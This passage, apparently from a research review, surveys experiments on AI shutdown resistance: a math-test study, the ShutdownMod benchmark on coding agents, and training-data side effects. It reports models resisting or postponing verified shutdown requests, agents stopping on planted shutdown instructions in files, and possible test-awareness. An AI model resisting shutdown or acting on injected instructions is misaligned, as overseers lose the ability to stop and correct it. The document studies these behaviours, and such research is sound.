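| Send the notice after the task is finished | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Say that the model will be erased and replaced | Stays the same | Stays the same | Increases |
| Shut down another program that the task needs | Stays the same | Stays the same | Ends |

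Telling o3 and GPT-5 to comply nearly ended their resistance to shutdown, which suggests that unclear priorities explain much of their behavior. Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the team clarified the instructions and explained that complying meant running the command again. It did not return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied every time the team sent the shutdown notice after they had submitted their answers.

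These results are evidence against a strong self-preservation motive in those models, but they are also consistent with a weak one that clear instructions can override. Some models may also have treated the notice as part of a puzzle, because a sudden shutdown is unusual in a math test.

Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain. Unclear priorities cannot easily account for a rate of 67% after the user had said that the shutdown should interrupt the task. A drive to finish the task or self-preservation could. Sending the shutdown notice after Grok 4's last answer would help to distinguish these two explanations.

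In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to push a very small model toward accepting shutdown by altering its internal activity. Some scenarios involved shutting down the model and others involved shutting down another process, which allows the comparison in the last row. The intervention changed the model's choice in only four scenarios. All four involved its own shutdown, but that is too few to show that the model treats its own case differently.

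### A dispute over what the math test shows

Some researchers use results like these to argue that developers will struggle to build capable agents that people can shut down before the agents cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad does not dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future models probably will unless developers intervene, but he argues that this is far from showing they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

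One of his objections is that carrying on with the math test did no harm. He argues that a request to stop in a dangerous situation would be different, because it would be evidence that continuing could end badly. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when its owner asks. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

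Thorstad's argument is close to the off-switch argument, and it depends on the agent drawing the right conclusion from a shutdown request and caring about it. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely changed their behavior when an instruction implied that a mistake would do more damage, so an urgent request might have less effect than Thorstad expects.

Thorstad also objects that this is one study of one task, and that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. The second point holds only for the versions of the task that include an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted at least 88% of the time, which matters if later models resemble them. Finally, Thorstad argues that clearer requests remove the resistance. He cites the DeepMind follow-up, which did not include Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently.

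Schlatter and colleagues could accept much of this criticism. According to Thorstad, they conclude only that in some leading systems and situations, resistance can arise and can be difficult to eliminate. They do not need to show that any model values its own survival. Almost any task is easier to finish while the agent is still running, so a drive to finish would give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

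They could also reply that a clear instruction helps only if someone thinks to write it. Even with the strongest wording, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 2% of the time. That rate may be tolerable in a math test, but not in an agent that controls a company's servers.

### Shutdown requests during coding work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown across many tasks instead of one. Their method turns a recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

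1. The researchers record an agent doing a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording at a chosen point and give the model everything up to there as its own history.
3. They insert a request to stop and observe the model's response.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from a trusted operator. If it checks, it gets another turn to respond. Postponing, refusing or continuing the task counts as failing to comply. The software blocks any commands the model tries to run.

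Biyani and colleagues used recordings of 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They wrote six shutdown messages and inserted each at ten points in every recording, which produced 63,000 tests across seven models. They also ran a smaller set of tests in which the model had no trusted operator and no way to check a signature.

The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

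| Model | Repairs, signature check | Command line, signature check | Developer sessions, signature check | Repairs, no check | Command line, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
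| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

When a signature check was available, all seven models complied most of the time, and four almost always did. They resisted shutdown far less often than the 88% to 95% seen in the math test, but this does not show that newer models have improved, because here a message told the model to stop, whereas the original math test only announced a shutdown. A fairer comparison is with the versions of the math test that told models to comply, where GPT-5 and o3 already resisted only 0% and 2% of the time.

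Without the signature check, the models failed to comply more often in 12 of the 14 comparisons. This fits the theory, because an unsigned message might come from anyone and is therefore weaker evidence of what the user wants. But the signature system also added a reminder to every request and instructions that named a trusted operator. These additions may have encouraged the models to obey, whether or not the signature resolved doubts about the sender.

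Agents can also be right to ignore a shutdown message. Biyani and colleagues hid one of the shutdown messages in files and query results that the agents read during command-line tasks, again without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Claude Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Gemini may therefore fail so rarely on genuine requests partly because it tends to stop whenever it reads an instruction to stop, whatever its source. A stranger could exploit this tendency, which has little to do with learning what the user wants.

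Some agents confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still did not stop. This happened in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, based on the published percentages. In one case, Kimi verified the request but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Telling the operator about the unsubmitted work would have been helpful, since she might not have known about it, but postponing the shutdown took the decision away from her.

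In about 18% of the failures in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for more time, but chose the action that postpones shutdown. This looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance.

Another language model sorted the reasons agents gave. In 26% to 34% of failures, depending on the type of task, the agent said the task came first or it had nearly finished. Doubts about the request were the most common reason in command-line tasks, at 39%, and most of those cases came from Qwen. In software repairs, agents gave no explanation for about half of the failures. The labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behavior.

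A drive to finish might also strengthen as a task nears its end. In software repairs, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But the failure rate was highest near the middle in command-line tasks and stayed roughly level in developer sessions, so the timing only partly supports this explanation.

Models may comply more often when they detect signs of a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for the repairs and command-line tasks, but 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for real conversations. Four models complied every time in those more realistic sessions, so obvious signs of a test probably don't explain their good results. The two models that made the estimates may still miss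 signs that the tested models detect.

The method measures only what an agent does after a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Whether acceptance survives further training

Developers often train a finished model further on examples of a particular kind of work. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied whether this can change behavior that the examples never mention. They searched for sets of about 150 examples that resemble ordinary training data but produce one of eight unwanted behaviors, including resistance to shutdown, and found more than 500 sets for each.

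To measure resistance, they told a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that someone was about to shut it down, or asked how it felt about the prospect. They used 80 such prompts, and a language model scored each reply from 0 for acceptance to 1 for clear resistance. Before the extra training, the average score was below 0.06.

Many training sets aimed at other behaviors also increased resistance to shutdown. In a sample of 64 sets, eight for each behavior, 67% increased it. Even if that includes all eight sets aimed at resistance, it also includes at least 35 of the other 56. This is not evidence that most ordinary training has the same effect, because the search had selected all 64 sets for producing some unwanted behavior.

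The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Ye and colleagues suggest that further training on the sets not aimed at resistance may simply have made the model more willing to discuss the subject, which gave it more chances to say something that counted as resistance.

The scoring may also make the result look more serious than it is. A reply scores 0.5 if the model says it would like to continue but accepts the decision. An average of 0.1 across 80 replies could therefore mean that the model clearly resisted in 8, or that it politely expressed a preference to continue in 16. In an assistance game, an agent can tell a person that it thinks stopping is a mistake and still defer to her.

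Many of the increases were modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. The model only talked about shutdown and had no task to abandon. The study shows that a little training on an unrelated subject can change what small models say about shutdown, but it does not show that an agent would stop obeying a real shutdown request. Researchers could test whether it would by running ShutdownMod on the same agent before and after further training.

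Ordinary training on human preferences may affect these statements too. Davaripour cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. Those results came from questionnaires, so they have the same limitation.

Developers can also train agents directly to accept shutdown. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded small simulated agents for having no preference about how long a run lasts. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down, or delay the shutdown and collect two. An ordinary agent delays, but an agent trained this way delays half the time, and collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

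Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. If delaying would let it collect 100 coins, it would still choose the short run half the time and average 50.5 coins. An agent in an assistance game would delay if it expected the person to want the extra coins, and stop if she told it to. Its willingness to stop would depend on its beliefs about her wishes, whereas the agents Cullen and colleagues trained need no such beliefs.

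### The uncertainty that the experiments left out

The off-switch argument depends on the model being unsure about what the user wants, but none of these experiments deliberately varied that uncertainty. Schlatter and colleagues changed how clearly the shutdown outranked the task, and Biyani and colleagues changed whether the agent could find out who had sent the request.

The six messages in ShutdownMod come closest, because some revealed more about the user's wishes than others. One said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's work, so finishing was clearly pointless. When the signature check was available, models failed to comply with this message least often in all three kinds of task. Another warned that the agent had nearly used up its budget, which did not suggest that anyone had lost interest in the work. In software repairs, this warning produced the most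 failures to comply, and Kimi once responded by hurrying to finish. The pattern fits the theory, but an agent whose only goal was to finish assigned tasks would also stop after a cancellation, because it would have no task left.

A better experiment would keep the shutdown message the same and vary how sure the agent is about the user's goal. Suppose an agent is about to update a customer database, and the instruction has two readings. Finishing the job as the user intended is worth 10, finishing it the wrong way is worth −20, and stopping is worth 0. The operator can see which reading the agent has chosen. She usually stops the agent only when it is wrong, but she mistakenly does the opposite at a known rate.

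If the agent is 90% sure of its reading and she errs 10% of the time, a request to stop lowers its confidence to

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

Continuing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent should stop. The next table gives the value of continuing after a stop request in four versions of the experiment.

| Agent's confidence before the request | Operator errs 10% of the time | Operator errs 1% of the time |
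|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | −17.5 |
| 99% | 7.5 | −5 |

The theory predicts that the agent will ignore the request in only one of the four versions, where it is very confident and the operator is less reliable. An agent that has simply learned to obey will stop in all four. Many developers would prefer that behavior, but it would not support the off-switch argument. If agents resist because of a drive to finish, how often they resist should depend more on how much work remains than on the figures in the table.

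The researchers could set the agent's confidence by including earlier messages that favor one reading, and show the operator's reliability through a record of her past decisions. They would also need to measure the agent's confidence just before the request, to tell overconfidence from a refusal to defer.
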